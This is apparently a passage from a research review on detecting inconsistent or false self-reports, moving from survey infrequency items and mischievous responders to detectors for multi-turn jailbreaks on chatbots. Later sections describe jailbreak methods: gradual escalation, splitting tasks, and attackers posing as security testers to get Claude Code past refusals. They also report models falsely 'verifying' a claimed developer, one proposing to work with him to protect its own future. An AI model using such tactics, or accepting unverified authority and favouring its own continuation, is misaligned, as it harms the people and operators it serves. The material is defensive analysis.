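| 4 items | 0.1% | 12% | 99.9% |
| 5 items | under 0.1% | 3% | 99.4% |

Kim and colleagues simulated these situations with 900 careful and 100 random respondents. When careful people missed 20% of items, excluding everyone with a miss removed 804 of the 900, which matches the formula. When careful people missed 5%, they report that it removed only 88, or 9.8%. Ten independent items should give about 40%, and 9.8% is close to what a 1% miss rate would produce, so that part of the simulation or its reporting probably contains an error. Correcting it would strengthen their case against excluding people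 for one miss.

The last column of the table overstates the chance of catching real careless people. Someone who answers the first seven items carefully, with a 5% chance of missing each, and the last three at random will miss at least three in total only about 63% of the time. The chance of catching someone who guesses is also lower when items have fewer answer options. A person who guesses on ten true-or-false items will miss at least three about 95% of the time. If the items have different numbers of options, the binomial formula no longer applies, but Kim and colleagues provide software for a generalised version that gives each item its own probability.

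The formula also assumes that honest misses are independent and that all careful people are equally likely to make them. But someone who has weak English or reads questions very literally may miss several items for the same reason. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 90% of careful people never miss an item and the other 10% miss half of them, so the average miss rate is still 5%. Excluding people for one miss now removes about 10% of careful people instead of 40%, but a cutoff of three misses removes 9.5% instead of 1%. The more lenient cutoff therefore hardly helps, and everyone it wrongly removes belongs to the same minority.

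Since researchers rarely know how often careful people miss an item, Kim and colleagues propose choosing the cutoff x that maximises

P(x) + F(x) − 1

where P(x) is the probability that a random responder misses at least x items, and F(x) is the share of the actual sample that would remain. This is a version of the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, with the share of people kept standing in for specificity. If all careless people answer at random, the substitution makes no difference to the choice of cutoff, because the expression then equals the true index multiplied by the share of careful people. If many are careless only some of the time, the chosen cutoff may be wrong.

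This method gave a cutoff of four misses in both student samples, which had 403 and 727 people. That cutoff flagged 8.0% and 7.2% of the students, whereas a cutoff of one miss would have flagged 67.5% and 36.4%. The poodle item alone accounts for much of the difference in the first sample, since 207 of the 272 students with at least one miss had failed it.

Nobody knew which students were careless, so Kim and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to compare how unusual the students' other answers were. In the first sample, students with four or more misses had distances 1.2 standard deviations above what chance would predict. For students with at least one miss, the difference was only 0.08. A stricter criterion will usually select a more extreme group, so the comparison doesn't prove that four is the best cutoff, but it does suggest that most students with one, two or three misses were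 answering the rest of the survey normally. *Using Infrequency Items to Screen Data for Careless Responding*, a later conference poster by Ramsey, Harris and Bowling (2022), reports that another way of classifying people improved the prediction of two outcomes more than error balancing did.

### Writing better items

Choosing better items may help more than adjusting the cutoff. *Infrequency Items As Measures of Careless Responding* (Ramsey, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) compared 51 items in a sample of 387 students. Two statistics, how often people failed an item and how much their answers varied, explained 84% of the differences in how well the items measured carelessness. A researcher can compute both from a small pilot. The finding comes from a single sample of students, though, so it may not generalise.

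*The Less Subtle, the Better* (Sexton, Ramsey and Bowling, 2024) tested whether these items should be disguised and found that obvious ones work better, even though a careless person could notice them. Presumably a subtle item gives careful people more room to disagree about what it means.

Kay designed the items in these scales to be clear without drawing attention to themselves. The scales balance items that people should agree with against items they should reject, and avoid proper nouns, rare words, numbers and odd punctuation. The items belong to a free collection of more than 660. Kay tested the scales in six studies, with samples that included people from the United States, India and Nigeria, and higher scores were associated with other signs of carelessness, such as short completion times. Testing in several countries is important because an answer that is nearly universal in one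 place may be less common in another. For example, "I have never used a computer" is a good bogus item only where almost everyone has used one.

Researchers have also worried that such questions annoy people. Huang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to surveys with or without infrequency items, once online with paid participants and once on paper in a workplace. The items did not lead to more negative reactions, and enjoyment increased marginally, perhaps because some people found the items funny. Other researchers warn people beforehand. The instructions quoted in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* told participants that a few questions would be "odd or silly", as a check on their attention.

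A check can also change how people behave afterwards. Kung and colleagues cite experiments by Hauser and Schwarz in which people who had just seen an instructional manipulation check spent longer on a reasoning task and relied less on intuition. Kung's team found no similar effect on ordinary survey answers in two studies with 816 participants in total. Still, they note that anyone who reads an instructed-response item can tell it is a check. This does little harm in a workplace survey, but it would matter more if the person had something to hide.

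Even good items have limits, and consistency indices often did better in the experiments by Goldammer and colleagues.

### Teenagers who answer for fun

The closest survey parallel to a deliberately hostile user is the mischievous responder, who gives extreme and untrue answers because they find it funny. The education researcher Joseph Robinson-Cimpian coined the term after a reviewer asked how he knew that all the teenagers who said they were gay on a survey really were. He suspected that anyone joking about that would joke about other things too.

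Robinson-Cimpian (2014), in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, analysed the answers of 11,829 high-school students. He chose ten questions that seemed unrelated to sexual orientation but had rare answers that a prankster might enjoy giving, such as being blind or exceptionally tall. He then counted each student's rare answers and compared the differences between groups when he included and excluded the students who gave many.

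The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Analytic method uncovers pranksters who tamper with surveys* reports that about 2% of students gave three or more rare answers. The share was 11.7% among students who said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning, and 1.5% among those who said they were heterosexual. Of the students with the most extreme answers, 80% said they were in one of those sexual minorities, 76% said they were transgender and 75% reported a physical disability. At least 31% must therefore have claimed all three, which is hard to explain unless some were joking.

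Removing the students with three or more rare answers cut the share of transgender students who reported frequent suicidal thoughts from over 25% to under 1%. It also shrank the difference between sexual-minority and heterosexual students in such thoughts by more than two-thirds. Potential pranksters had also inflated the difference in recent cocaine use from 4 to 12 percentage points, according to the American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2014). Because minority groups are small, a few jokers from the majority can make up a large part of one and distort its results.

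However, Phillips, Felt and colleagues argue in *A Response to Cimpian and Timmer (2020)* that this kind of screening can remove honest members of the minority. They object that some screening questions in later work asked about pregnancy, asthma and carrying a gun to school, which other studies had linked to sexual-minority status among young people. A student who truthfully reports several of these looks like a prankster. If the difference between groups shrinks after researchers remove such students, that doesn't show the screening worked, because removing honest students with real problems would also shrink it.

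The critics also complain that the cutoff is arbitrary and that nobody had asked the supposed pranksters why they answered as they did. Confusing questions, reading difficulties, fatigue and data-entry errors can all produce strange answers. The critics prefer the term "inaccurate responders" and recommend simple attention checks that have one correct answer and no connection to sexual orientation. Such checks would avoid the bias, but they would miss a prankster who reads the questions and answers the easy ones correctly. The critics accept the method when researchers first exclude questions associated with minority status, as one of them had done in earlier work.

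Later research supports part of the original finding. *2017 YRBS Mischievous Responders*, the project page for Cimpian (2019), describes a replication on a national survey, with the analysis planned in advance. Removing suspected pranksters could halve the overall differences between sexual-minority and heterosexual boys, and almost eliminate those in cocaine and heroin use. But the result depended heavily on the method, and statistical adjustment without removing anyone had almost no effect. NYU Steinhardt's *Mischievous Responders*, which summarises this later work, says that pranksters probably have virtually no effect on the higher risks of bullying and suicidal thoughts. The 2014 result for suicidal thoughts was very different, possibly because that analysis looked at *frequent* suicidal thoughts, an extreme answer that may appeal more to someone who is joking.

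### Trap questions in a chat

All this evidence comes from questionnaires, where people expect a long list of questions. An assistant that suddenly asked the nurse whether all her friends were aliens would interrupt her work and reveal that it was checking her. A serious user might reasonably be annoyed, even though survey participants were not. An adversarial user would almost certainly pass, since jailbreaking a model takes more attention than ticking boxes, and an AI program typing on someone's behalf might pass too. A question that only a real nurse could answer would be more useful, but it would test her claimed identity instead of her attention.

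A less obtrusive method would copy Robinson-Cimpian and count unusual claims that users make on their own. The detector would have to consider combinations, because claims are rarely independent. For three claims a, b and c, the probability that a user truthfully makes all of them is

P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a and b)

where P(b | a) is the probability of b among people for whom a is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of an assistant's users are nurses and 5% of all users work nights. If the two were unrelated, 0.1% of users would be nurses who work nights. But if 40% of nurses work nights, the real figure is 0.8%, eight times as high. A detector that simply multiplied the separate rates would find ordinary nurses suspicious.

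Users also differ in how much they reveal about themselves. A survey with ten infrequency items gives everybody ten chances to miss one, but a user who chats with an assistant for months may mention a hundred facts about themselves. If each fact independently has a 5% chance of being unusual, 88% of honest users who mention that many will mention at least three unusual ones. The cutoff that wrongly removed 1% of careful people in the survey would flag nearly everyone who talks a lot. The detector would have to adjust for the number of claims. People also choose which facts to mention, and someone with two rare diseases is likely to bring up both because they are the reason for asking for help.

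The rates would also have to come from the right population. An assistant for hospital staff has many more nurses among its users than a homework helper does. Phillips and colleagues warn that what is rare among all users may be common in a particular minority. The MMPI partly solves this problem by comparing psychiatric patients with each other as well as with the general public. An operator could similarly check how unusual a claim is among people with the same occupation or illness, but would need trustworthy data about each group. Data from unverified users would include liars' claims.

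Even with perfect norms, counting rare claims would probably catch pranksters, who want to be outrageous, more easily than adversarial users who invent a profession and want the assistant to believe it. A detector might flag the nurse because she claimed both to have worked for eleven years and not yet to have qualified, which is an unusual combination, but it would have had nothing unusual to count if she had said only that she was a nurse.

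## Scoring consistency in a conversation

A detector that asks no questions has to work with whatever users say. Before it can look for contradictions, it has to turn their messages into something like a set of questionnaire answers. The procedure described here combines parts of existing systems, but nobody seems to have tested the full procedure on users' statements about themselves.

### From messages to claims

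The detector first extracts claims by rewriting what users say about themselves as short, separate statements. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault et al., 2025) does this with chatbots' answers to check them for factual errors. It instructs a language model to list what a sentence presupposes as well as what it asserts. For example, "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields one claim about embroidery and another about the speaker. A detector would need to list presuppositions to notice the nurse's contradiction, because she never states that she is unqualified and only presupposes it when she says "before I finally qualify".

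Extracting claims from a whole message is better than extracting them sentence by sentence, since later sentences often refer back to earlier ones. Lewis and colleagues found that splitting messages into sentences lowered the accuracy of an older claim-checking method by 4% to 12%. The extractor also needs the assistant's messages, because a reply such as "yes, since 2015" means little without the question. But it shouldn't attribute to the user something that only the assistant said. For example, a user who doesn't object when the assistant writes "as a registered nurse, you'll know this" hasn't claimed to be registered.

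People don't entirely agree on what a text claims. Lewis and colleagues had three linguistics students correct lists of claims that a model had extracted. On average, 75% of the claims in any two students' combined lists were on both. The students had started from the same list, so people working from scratch would probably agree less.

The next step is to normalise the claims, which means putting them into a common form. "Eleven years", said in 2026, becomes a start date of around 2015, so that it agrees with "twelve years" said in 2027. Each record should include the user's exact words so that a reviewer can check the interpretation. If a word has several meanings, as "nurse" does, the record should keep all of them, because a detector that chooses one too early may find a contradiction that the user didn't make.

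The table shows how this might work for the nurse, with a few more invented lines.

| The user writes | Recorded claim | Use in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "I've been a nurse for eleven years" | Has worked as some kind of nurse since about 2015 | Yes |
| "before I finally qualify" | Does not yet have some qualification | Yes |
| "I mostly do nights" | Usually works night shifts | Yes |
| "Sorry, I meant twelve years, not eleven" | Has worked as some kind of nurse since about 2014 | Replaces the earlier date |
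| "My flatmate's a pharmacist" | Has a flatmate | Yes, but the job is the flatmate's |
| "I'm the new doctor on your ward", to the character Marta | None | No, it belongs to the story |

To leave out the last line, the detector has to track where a story begins and ends. If it isn't clear whether a statement belongs to the story, ignoring the statement is safer.

### Comparing the claims

Two claims are comparable if they describe the same person, attribute and period. The nurse's night shifts are not comparable with her length of service, because either claim can be true without the other. Her eleven years of nursing and her missing qualification are comparable, because both concern her professional status. A classifier then labels each pair that seems comparable as agreeing, contradicting or unrelated. The "unrelated" label is useful because some of these pairs turn out not to be comparable.

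The detector should then discount changes the user has announced, such as the correction from eleven years to twelve. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for scoring chatbots' answers, similarly distinguishes a chatbot's own inconsistencies from updates the user has authorised. Its diagnostic test has only six conversations, so it is weak evidence that the distinction works in practice.

*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) defines such changes more precisely. It labels a user's latest message as normal dialogue, an explicit revision or an implicit conflict. In an explicit revision, the user announces a change or gives a new value for an earlier requirement. An implicit conflict is one the reader has to infer. In the paper's example, a user plans a family holiday with children and then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night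 jazz show.

These definitions suit users' requests better than their claims about themselves. Someone who asks for 300 words and later for 500 has presumably changed their mind. But someone who claims eleven years of experience and later, without comment, claims three has contradicted themselves, since people can't change their past. A detector for claimed identities should therefore treat a new value as a correction only if the user signals that the old one was wrong or that their circumstances have changed.

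### Whether models notice a user's contradictions

Most datasets of contradictions in dialogue concern chatbots. According to the review by Wang and colleagues, Dialogue NLI tests whether a chatbot's lines fit the character it is playing, and DECODE tests whether the last line of a dialogue contradicts an earlier one. CDConv, a Chinese dataset, includes cases where a chatbot contradicts itself within a sentence or confuses the two speakers' roles.

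Wang and colleagues provide the closest test with human users. Their benchmark, UC-Bench, has 300 English and Chinese dialogues built from three collections of real chats. The dialogues average about three turns, and 127 end in an implicit conflict. The best general-purpose model, Kimi K2.6, detected 55% of these conflicts, while Claude Opus 4.8 detected 43% and GPT-5.5 only 11%. The models often misclassified implicit conflicts as normal dialogue. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that an operator can't assume a capable model will detect such conflicts.

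Training helped more than model size did. After Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,487 mostly artificial examples, it recognised 84% of the implicit conflicts, compared with 13% before. It did slightly better when it saw only the beginning and end of each assistant message than when it saw the whole message or none of it. Wang and colleagues report precision only as an average over the three labels, so we can't tell how many of the flagged conflicts were real. Some other models recognised over 90% of the conflicts after the same training but had lower overall scores, possibly because they raised more false alarms.

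Running the check separately from the assistant also seems worthwhile. On a subset of 60 conflicts, Wang and colleagues let 16 models reply to the user without telling them to look for anything. On average, the models pointed out the conflict in only 20% of replies.

People miss contradictions too. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), annotators read documents in which the researchers had planted contradictions. They noticed 84 of the 100 cases where a document contradicted itself or another document, but only 17 of 40 "conditional" contradictions, which depend on further information. The paper takes this as evidence that the planted contradictions were subtle, but some of them may not have been contradictions at all, which may also be true of the nurse's statements. If people disagree about such cases, reliable labels for training a classifier will also be hard to produce.

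### How false contradictions add up

Small error rates add up here as they do with infrequency items, only faster, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of claims. With n claims there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten claims make

10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs

Suppose that an honest user makes ten consistent claims, and the classifier wrongly labels 2% of pairs as contradictions. If its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false contradiction is

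1 − 0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 0.60

The classifier would then wrongly flag at least one contradiction in about 60% of honest conversations. To keep this figure at 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one pair in 880.

| Pairs compared | Honest conversations with at least one false contradiction | With at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 45 (ten claims) | 60% | 23% |
| 190 (twenty claims) | 98% | 90% |

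An operator can greatly reduce false contradictions by comparing only claims about the same attribute. If six of the 45 pairs are comparable, the classifier detects a false contradiction in 11% of honest conversations. Requiring two contradictions lowers this to 0.6%.

However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the extractor wrongly records that the nurse is registered, the mistake can affect every pair that includes the claim. Suppose the 45 pairs fall into 15 groups of three, and the classifier gets all three pairs in a group wrong 2% of the time. Only 26% of honest conversations would then contain a false contradiction, but each of those would contain at least three, so requiring two contradictions would no longer help.

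A better measure than the number of contradictions is the smallest number of claims the detector would have to remove to make the rest consistent. If one misread claim conflicts with three others, removing it resolves all three contradictions, so they count as one. A reviewer would also know to check that claim first.

### How little a few pairs can show

Comparing only claims about the same attribute leaves fewer false contradictions, but it also leaves little to measure. Suppose that a user has made six comparable pairs of claims and that one pair is contradictory. The observed rate is 17%, but chance plays a large part with so few pairs. A 95% confidence interval shows which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower limit is the rate p at which one or more contradictions would occur only 2.5% of the time:

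1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.004

Its upper limit is the rate at which no more than one contradiction would occur only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁶ + 6p(1 − p)⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.64

The user's true rate could therefore be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. Even if none of the six pairs contained a contradiction, the rate could be as high as 46%. Ten contradictions in 60 pairs would narrow the interval to between about 8% and 29%, but few users will say that much about themselves. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent and that the classifier labelled them all correctly, so the real uncertainty is greater.

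One way to avoid overreacting is to start from the rate that is typical of honest users and adjust it gradually. Nobody has measured this rate, but suppose it is 2%. The detector could treat each new user as if it had already seen 50 of their pairs, one of them contradictory. After one contradiction in six further pairs, the estimate would be

(1 + 1) / (50 + 6) ≈ 3.6%

which is far below the observed 17%. Even five contradictions in six pairs would raise it only to about 11%. The choice of 50 is arbitrary, and a smaller number would make the detector react faster.

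An operator may need to know what a user's contradictions are about rather than their average rate. If a chatbot answers a question about sedatives more frankly because of the user's stated profession, one contradiction about that profession is more relevant than several about things that didn't affect the answer, such as her breakfast. The detector should therefore show a reviewer the conflicting statements along with any score.

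### What becomes of the survey indices

The same difficulties affect the survey indices. Most of these indices have some counterpart in a conversation, but the counterparts lack much of what makes the indices work in a survey.

| Survey index | Possible counterpart | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run | Repeated messages | People often repeat a request because the first answer was poor |
| Within-person variability | Variation in message length, tone or topic | There is no common scale, and different tasks call for different messages |
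| Psychometric synonyms and antonyms | Claims with similar or opposite meanings | Too few users make the same claims to find pairs by correlation |
| Even-odd or resampled consistency | Agreement between random halves of a user's claims | Few users describe several topics more than once |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from verified users with the same claimed identity | Most values are missing, and verified users are hard to find |
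| Guttman errors | Rare claims without the common ones that usually accompany them | Not mentioning something is different from answering no |
| lz | Probability of the user's claims under a model of the claimed identity | The model must also predict what people choose to mention |
| VRIN | Number of contradictory pairs | Each user has different pairs |
| TRIN | Agreement with opposite suggestions from the assistant | The assistant seldom makes opposite suggestions |

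VRIN's count of contradictory pairs is probably the easiest check to apply to conversations, because it needs no correlations between users. A clinician can compare a VRIN score with those of thousands of people who answered the same pairs, but a chatbot operator would have to collect transcripts from users known to be honest and work out how many contradictions are normal for a given number of comparable pairs.

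Contradictions may also be rare, so building such norms would take many conversations. Lewis and colleagues deliberately included 20 conversations in which a model had flagged contradictions, and their annotators still agreed on only 8 contradicted claims out of 888. Those were chatbots' claims about facts, so the rate for users talking about themselves could be quite different.

No published study appears to have validated a psychometric consistency index on real adversarial users, so the accuracy figures from questionnaires may not apply to conversations.

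### Detectors that look across several turns

Many of the other kinds of detectors that researchers have tested on adversarial conversations look for multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages that may each look harmless. Such an attacker has no particular need to contradict themselves. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes MHJ, a dataset of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, and notes that skilled attackers exploit the coherence of a conversation. Each request seems to follow naturally from the last, so a detector that looks for incoherence could miss these attackers.

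Kulkarni and Namer (2025), in *Temporal Context Awareness*, say that their method verifies consistency across turns, which makes it sound close to the survey approach. After each turn t, it calculates a risk score:

Rₜ = αRₜ₋₁ + βIₜ + γPₜ

Here Rₜ₋₁ is the previous score, Iₜ is a language model's rating of the latest exchange, and Pₜ adds up warning signs such as a change of language or topic, or prohibited content. The method warns the user when the score reaches 1.65 and blocks the conversation at 2.475. The score mainly measures changes of topic and escalation towards harm, because the listed warning signs don't include contradictions in what users say about themselves.

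Kulkarni and Namer work through one conversation from MHJ, in which a story moves from legal ambiguities to serious crimes. They don't give the weights for this example, but the published scores fit α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, if the weights add up to 1 and the score starts at zero:

0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.12 (warn)

0.3 × 2.12 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 3.256 (block)

With these weights, the language model's rating of 5 for the second exchange contributes 2.5, which is by itself enough to block the conversation. The example therefore doesn't show that the conversation's history improved the decision. Kulkarni and Namer report no overall detection or false-positive rate, but they do report that changing the weights or thresholds by 10 to 15% could cause too many false alarms or dangerous misses.

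*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) has much stronger evidence behind it. It trains a model to reason about the conversation before each reply and look for 11 signs of manipulation, including claims of authority, academic pretexts, gradual escalation and splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. The method measures manipulation and escalation towards harm, and self-contradiction is not one of the signs.

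The model then writes an innocent and an adversarial interpretation of what the user wants and rates how plausible each one is from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers, answers cautiously or refuses. The nurse would show at least two of the signs, since she mentions a profession and an exam. Because the model also considers an innocent explanation, it has a reason not to refuse on those grounds alone.

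Miah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples from 4,000 adversarial conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 on sensitive but harmless topics. They tested it with seven automated attack methods and 120 harmful requests not used in training. The attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% against the original model and 31.4% against the best competing defence. The two attack methods that were also new to the model succeeded about 20% of the time. The trained model detected signs of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and 85% at the seventh, and almost never in benign conversations.

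After training, the model also fully answered 93% of harmless prompts that might sound harmful, about the same as before. That is a good result, but most, if not all, of these prompts were single messages, so the experiments don't show how often the model would wrongly treat an honest nurse as suspicious during a long conversation about sedatives.

A detector can also learn from whole conversations without a list of warning signs. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, trained a classifier that first summarises each turn numerically and then looks for patterns across turns. It reached an F1 score of 0.94 (a measure combining precision and sensitivity) on 14,038 conversations. The strongest competitor, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.07 lower and had twice the false-positive rate. The classifier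 is designed to find harmful intent spread across a conversation and doesn't measure contradictions separately.

### The length of the conversation as a false clue

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) uses the path of a conversation to try to predict whether an attack will succeed. An encoder converts each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar wording or meaning are close together. The conversation then becomes a path through a space with thousands of dimensions, and the paper measures its length, speed and changes in direction. These features capture drift in the conversation's language and topic, but they don't test whether the user's statements can all be true.

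The researchers generated 7,525 attacks with Crescendo, an automated method that gradually moves a conversation towards a harmful request. A model played the attacker against four target models, and 69.6% of the attacks succeeded. Two simple classifiers predicted success from the shape of each conversation's path, with an AUC of 0.99.

This was almost entirely due to the number of turns. An attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, but every failed attack continued to the limit of eight turns. Removing the number of turns from the data didn't help, because conversations with more turns also have longer paths, and the classifiers used path length instead.

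Ozmen and Majumdar therefore kept only the first six turns of each conversation that lasted that long. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The classifiers caught about two-thirds of the attacks that later succeeded, but only around 30% of the attacks they flagged succeeded, compared with 22% of all attacks in the sample. With only the first two turns, the AUC was still 0.61. Llama Guard, a model that screens messages for harmful content, had an AUC of 0.57 on six turns and 0.49, about chance, on four.

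To estimate how much of the original result came from length, the researchers convert each AUC into d′, the distance between successful and failed attacks in standard deviations:

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.991 corresponds to a d′ of 3.35, and an AUC of 0.70 to a d′ of 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared d′ values add up to the total squared d′. Shape then accounts for 0.74² / 3.35², or about 5%, of that total, and length for the other 95%.

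This is only a rough estimate because the two AUCs come from different samples. Of about 5,200 successful attacks, about 4,600 ended before the sixth turn, so the second analysis excluded them. The signal might be stronger or weaker for those attacks. More importantly, all 7,525 conversations were attacks, so the experiment tested only whether the path can distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. An operator would first need to distinguish attackers from other users.

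### Changes inside the model

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, does include benign conversations, and measures changes inside the model instead of in the text. A language model represents the conversation so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Kulkarni records the activations vₜ at one layer of the model at each user turn and adds up how far they have moved:

Cₜ = ‖v₂ − v₁‖ + ‖v₃ − v₂‖ + … + ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖

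A classifier uses this total, four other measures of movement and the activations themselves. It flags a conversation if the estimated probability of an attack exceeds 0.5 at any turn. Kulkarni theorizes that attackers move the model further because they first build trust, then change direction and then escalate. The method predicts escalation from drift in the model's internal state, so it doesn't directly show whether the user has changed their story or only the subject.

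On a mixed test set of 1,797 conversations, the best version caught 89.4% of attacks with a reported false-positive rate of 2.4%. Most of the attacks were artificial, however. For the same version, the results by source were:

| Source of the test conversations | Attacks | Caught | Benign conversations | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 597 | 95.5% | 200 | 2.0% |
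| SafeDialBench, a safety benchmark | 200 | 100% | 0 | None to test |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, real chats | 166 | 55.3% | 634 | 5.4% |

The detection rates for the three sources are consistent with the overall 89.4%. The false-positive rates are not consistent with the overall 2.4%, because 2.0% of 200 conversations and 5.4% of 634 come to about 38 conversations, or 4.6%. Kulkarni doesn't explain the difference. The results on real chats are the most relevant to an operator. In those chats, detection rates ranged from 52 to 58% across the four models tested, and false-positive rates ranged from 5 to 7%.

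Even those results cover more than jailbreaks, because Kulkarni treated a real chat message as adversarial if OpenAI's moderation system had flagged it, and people can write offensive messages without trying to get around a model's rules. The detector also needed real conversations in its training data. When Kulkarni trained it only on artificial ones, it flagged 99% of the benign real conversations.

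The confound that Ozmen and Majumdar found may affect this detector too. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the data because it revealed the conversation's length, but the total movement Cₜ also increases with every turn. On real chats with more than 20 turns, the detector caught only 31 to 42% of attacks, and Kulkarni suggests that long benign conversations also accumulate a lot of movement. A fairer test would compare attacks and benign conversations of the same length.

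An operator also needs access to the model's activations and has to train a new detector for each model. In Kulkarni's experiments, detectors that used only the movement measures did little better than chance on average when transferred to another model.

### When repetition looks like probing

Simple behavioural checks avoid these technical demands but may work poorly for ordinary users. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose programs to monitor systems in which several AI agents exchange messages. One component checks for bursts of more than eight messages in ten seconds, repeated probing and unusual message lengths. Because it measures repetition and pace, it resembles survey checks for response time and long runs of identical answers more than a check for contradictions.

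Gosmar and Dahl tested the method on 100 artificial conversations of 7 to 12 turns. It caught 40 of the 50 adversarial conversations, including every case of repeated probing, message bursts and gradual escalation. It missed the ten in which the attacker switched between senders. A set of four text patterns caught those ten and the 13 cases of gradual escalation, without any false alarms. Together, the two methods caught all 50.

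But the behavioural check also flagged 25 of the 50 benign conversations. These were exactly the ones that contained legitimate repeated questions. The check doesn't examine what the messages mean, so it can't distinguish someone probing for a weakness from someone who didn't understand the first answer.

The false-positive rate was 50% partly because the researchers' test used repeated questions for half of the benign conversations. If these made up 4%, and the check still flagged all of them and no other benign conversations, the rate would be 4%. An operator would therefore need to know how often honest users repeat themselves. Gosmar and Dahl suggest passing the check's output to a language model that can interpret the messages, but they did not test this on the multi-turn conversations.

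## Checking a claimed identity by asking questions

If a user has said too little to compare, the assistant could ask for more. It could test the nurse's knowledge by asking how she would monitor a sedated patient, or test her story by asking which exam she is taking in June, though neither answer would show who she is.

If she replies that she is a nursing assistant finishing her degree, the contradiction disappears. But somebody who had invented the nurse could give the same explanation, and would have learned from the question that their story needed one. In the mock-crime study, nearly a third of people were misclassified based on consistency even though they had to answer quickly, whereas a chatbot user can take an hour to reply.

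A correct answer to a nursing question counts as evidence only to the extent that nurses are more likely than other people to give it:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(correct | nurse) / P(correct | not a nurse)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant starts with a 50% probability that the user is a nurse, and that 90% of nurses and 30% of other people would answer its question correctly. A correct answer then raises the probability to 75%. If people who aren't nurses can look up the answer or ask a second chatbot, perhaps 85% of them will get it right, and a correct answer then raises the probability to only 51%.

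### A test that the model writes and marks itself

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* shows what can happen when a model tries to verify someone this way. ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 all at first rejected the user's unsupported claim to be their developer. So did Llama 3.2, an older model that the researchers ran on a Windows computer and tested with a longer series of messages.

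The researchers then asked for a test to distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user. They prepared detailed answers outside the model under test, using public information about the model family and general engineering knowledge. They let the four hosted models choose a verdict of "Verified", "Not Verified" or "Cannot Verify".

Claude declined to write a test because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT asked about things like the person's public role and when they worked on the model. It treated the exercise as a test of knowledge and returned "Cannot Verify".

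The other three accepted the claim. Qwen decided that the answers went beyond public knowledge, returned "Verified", welcomed the user as a member of the original team and offered to help with the codebase. Mistral asked for details such as an undisclosed dataset and proprietary evaluation metrics. It had no record of the right answers, but it judged the user's answers consistent with what a developer would know. Llama concluded that the user was its original developer and suggested working together to protect its future.

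In each of these three cases, the same model wrote the questions, graded the answers and decided who the user was. Harder questions wouldn't solve the problem, because a user can get convincing answers from a leaked document, a colleague or another model, and the model asking the questions would still have nothing to check those answers against. The experiment also doesn't show that the three models could tell good answers from bad ones. The researchers always supplied detailed answers and the paper reports no comparison with somebody who bluffed, so a model that accepted any fluent technical prose would have produced the same result.

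The verdict doesn't seem to have given the user any new permissions. The researchers asked Qwen and Mistral whether it changed their safety rules, their tool permissions or the user's access to non-public information, and both answered no. These answers are weak evidence because they are only the models' predictions of their own behavior. The evidence from Llama is somewhat better because it refused when the researchers asked for specific secrets, such as passwords for other services and internal network addresses. It did describe what it claimed were its hidden settings and infrastructure, but some of those details conflicted with the Windows computer it was running on.

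The paper reports one outcome for each of the five models and no repeat runs. The results show that a model can convince itself that it has verified an identity when it hasn't. One run per model is too few to tell how often any of them would do this, or whether Claude and ChatGPT would refuse again if someone worded the request differently.

A false verdict could do more damage in a system with memory. If an assistant summarises the conversation as "role: developer, status: verified", another program may later treat this as fact. The researchers did not observe this, but they recommend that every stored identity include who issued it, how strong the evidence was and when it expires, and that nothing a user or model writes can change those fields. A consistency detector should likewise record that a user *claims* to be a nurse, however many nursing questions she has answered.

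### Attackers who posed as security testers

Attackers have already used a false professional identity against an AI system. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the attackers told it they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

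Anthropic's shorter summary differs slightly from the full report. It says the attackers told Claude that *it* worked for a cybersecurity firm. This would be a role-play persona, and the attackers might have said nothing about themselves that a detector could compare. In the full report, the attackers claimed an identity for themselves, which they would have had to keep consistent. They may have done both.

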